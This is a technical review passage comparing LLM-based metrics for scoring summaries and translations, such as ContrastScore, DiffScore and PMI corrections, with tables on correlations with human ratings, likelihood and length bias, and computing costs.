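The table compares three ways of scoring SummEval summaries, which are a strong model alone, the average of a strong and a weak model's probabilities, and ContrastScore. The weak model has 3 billion parameters in both families. The first four rows are Pearson correlations with human ratings. Likelihood bias is the BiasScore of Ohi and colleagues, and length bias is the correlation between a metric's scores and summary length.

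| Measure | Llama 8B | Llama, average | Llama, ContrastScore | Qwen 7B | Qwen, average | Qwen, ContrastScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.588 | 0.587 | 0.587 | 0.560 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| Coherence | 0.368 | 0.414 | 0.462 | 0.371 | 0.378 | 0.384 |
| Fluency | 0.539 | 0.544 | 0.575 | 0.510 | 0.521 | 0.557 |
| Relevance | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.334 |
| Likelihood bias | 0.381 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.398 | 0.369 | 0.329 |
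| Length bias | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.201 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.329 |

ContrastScore improved agreement with consistency ratings for Qwen but not for Llama, and simply averaging the two Qwen models produced about half of that gain. Agreement with fluency ratings rose in both families, so ContrastScore improved the metric without separating fluency from fidelity.

The fall in likelihood bias also needs care. Let L be the likelihood, M the metric and H the human ratings, all on the same scale. The BiasScore is then roughly

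[r(L, M) − r(L, H)] / √(2 − 2 × r(M, H))

Adding random noise to a metric can lower its BiasScore while making the metric worse. If a metric is simply the likelihood and has a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings, its BiasScore is 0.5. Adding noise until its correlation with likelihood falls to 0.8 lowers its correlation with human ratings to 0.4 and its BiasScore to about 0.27. ContrastScore's correlations with human ratings mostly rose, so noise is not a good explanation for its lower bias.

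When translations were scored without a reference, the average correlation across three language pairs rose from 0.566 to 0.572 for Llama and from 0.540 to 0.567 for Qwen. Likelihood bias fell from 0.352 to 0.137 for Llama and from 0.463 to 0.287 for Qwen. But the negative relationship with length grew stronger, from −0.500 to −0.632 for Llama and from −0.460 to −0.579 for Qwen, so longer translations were penalized more.

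Wang and colleagues also tried the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, the closest equivalent of PMI, but its correlations with consistency ratings were only 0.44 to 0.49. They point out that the ratio is the same whether both models give a token a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Since both models are given the article, dividing also removes whatever they both correctly learned from it.

### DiffScore: recovering hidden tokens

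Lai and colleagues argue that the left-to-right order of BARTScore and GPTScore is part of the problem. DiffScore, from May 2026, uses LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to fill in hidden tokens. The evaluator picks a masking rate between 0 and 1, hides each token of the candidate with that probability, and measures how well the model recovers the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. It repeats this with K different patterns, normally 20:

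DiffScore(y | x) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/|Mₖ|) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, visible tokens of y), with i running over the hidden positions Mₖ

Here x is the source and y is the candidate. (The paper's general formula also divides by the candidate's length, which is inconsistent with its description of the result as a mean per token.) Scoring y without x gives the text-alone score, and subtracting that from the score with x gives the PMI.

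The masking rate affects what the score measures. On SummEval, agreement with fluency ratings was highest when at most half of the tokens were masked. The best rate was 60% for consistency and 90% for coherence and relevance. At 90%, the model has few neighbouring words to rely on.

Lai and colleagues tested whether PMI separates fluency from relevance by altering SummEval summaries in two ways. They created fluent but irrelevant text by replacing a summary with a good summary of another article. For example, an article about Donald Sterling was paired with a summary about the footballer Harry Kane. They created clumsy but relevant text by swapping, repeating or deleting words and changing articles and prepositions. One result was "V. must Stiviano pay back $2.6 million on gift from Donald Sterling."

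| Metric | Summary | Conditional score | Text-alone score | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Unaltered | −1.36 | −3.97 | +2.61 |
| BARTScore | Fluent, irrelevant | −4.23 | −3.97 | −0.26 |
| BARTScore | Clumsy, relevant | −3.01 | −5.28 | +2.27 |
| DiffScore | Unaltered | −1.53 | −3.41 | +1.88 |
| DiffScore | Fluent, irrelevant | −3.30 | −3.42 | +0.11 |
| DiffScore | Clumsy, relevant | −2.84 | −4.61 | +1.77 |

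(The conditional scores for unaltered text are the sums of the other two columns.)

In Lai and colleagues' own results, BARTScore achieves this kind of separation, which they describe as "structurally unattainable" for left-to-right models. Its PMI is 2.53 higher for the clumsy, relevant summaries than for the fluent, irrelevant ones, while DiffScore's is only 1.66 higher. DiffScore's separation is still cleaner, because clumsiness lowered its PMI by 0.11, compared with 0.34 for BARTScore, and its PMI values for irrelevant summaries varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.28 against 0.61.

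The test is also easy, because even the uncorrected conditional score ranks the clumsy, relevant summaries above the fluent, irrelevant ones for both metrics. Here PMI only reduces the penalty for clumsy wording. BARTScore's conditional score fell by 1.65 when the wording got worse, and 1.31 of that drop came from the text-alone score.

DiffScore's benchmark results do not show whether PMI measures fidelity better, because Lai and colleagues used the conditional score to predict fidelity ratings.

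### What the corrections cost

PMI's bias toward unusual text is clearest when a model uses PMI to generate text. Nandwani and colleagues had a dialogue model choose each token by a weighted sum of its log-probability and its PMI. Grammatical errors appeared in 7.4% of replies with no weight on PMI and in 54.8% with half the weight on it. With all the weight on PMI, the output was not English, and one reply began "Cheyne Lauren sisters Vel Lauren wear Ralph".

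PMI-Faith scored this gibberish lower than ordinary replies, with an average of 0.34 compared with 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because it took its probabilities from a different model. At the same half weight, restricting the choice to the most probable tokens, which together held 60% of the probability, kept grammatical errors to 11.8%. A milder setting raised PMI-Faith from 0.52 to 0.58 without lowering overlap with the reference replies. Human raters also found PMI-guided replies more faithful, but copying may explain some of that. In an example about car insurance, the reply repeats two sentences of the document almost word for word.

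Corrections also take more computing. Nandwani and colleagues estimate that the second pass could halve the speed of generation. The slowdown is smaller in evaluation, because the text-alone pass does not include the article. ContrastScore processed 39 summaries a second with a 3-billion and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 26 for the 8-billion-parameter model alone. Adding a weak model to the 8-billion one slowed it to between 19 and 23. DiffScore takes 0.88 seconds per summary, 88 times as long as BARTScore. A version with five masking patterns takes 0.24 seconds and keeps about 95% of the agreement with human ratings.

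Users also need both probabilities, which many commercial providers hide. *PromptNCE* (2026) tests whether a model can estimate them when asked in words. Its prompts gave the best estimates of conditional probability on three datasets with PMI values derived from human data. For PMI itself, methods that estimate the two probabilities separately performed about equally well.

### Single false words

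PMI removes the reward for ordinary wording, but a single false word can still be hard to detect. Like the conditional score, PMI is a sum or an average over all the tokens, so the other tokens in a long summary can obscure the effect of one false token.

Methods that correct for fluency can do worse than plain likelihood scores on tests with small errors. Average PMI did worse than the average conditional score on FIB's simple edits, and CoCo did worse than BARTScore on BUMP's one-error pairs. This may be because planted errors often make the wording less natural, and the corrections make the scores less sensitive to that clue.

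SugarCrepe avoids much of that problem because its false captions read naturally, and partial subtraction did help there. But each caption is one short sentence, so an error accounts for more of the score than it would in a summary.

Jia and colleagues examined natural errors by type, mixing faithful summaries with small samples of faulty ones (50 per type from FRANK-CNN and 10 per type from FRANK-XSUM). The comparisons that subtract a text-alone score worked best on the group of errors that includes information from outside the article. The comparison with a copy did best overall, but on FRANK-CNN its correlation was only 0.14 for errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

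Wang and colleagues tested ContrastScore against human ratings of whole texts, not on planted errors. The altered summaries used to test DiffScore do not include single-word errors either. Rank19 comes closer because it pairs correct sentences with incorrect ones, but Lai and colleagues ran DiffScore on it without subtracting the text-alone score. Without further training, this version chose the correct sentence 79.6% of the time, the same as BARTScore.
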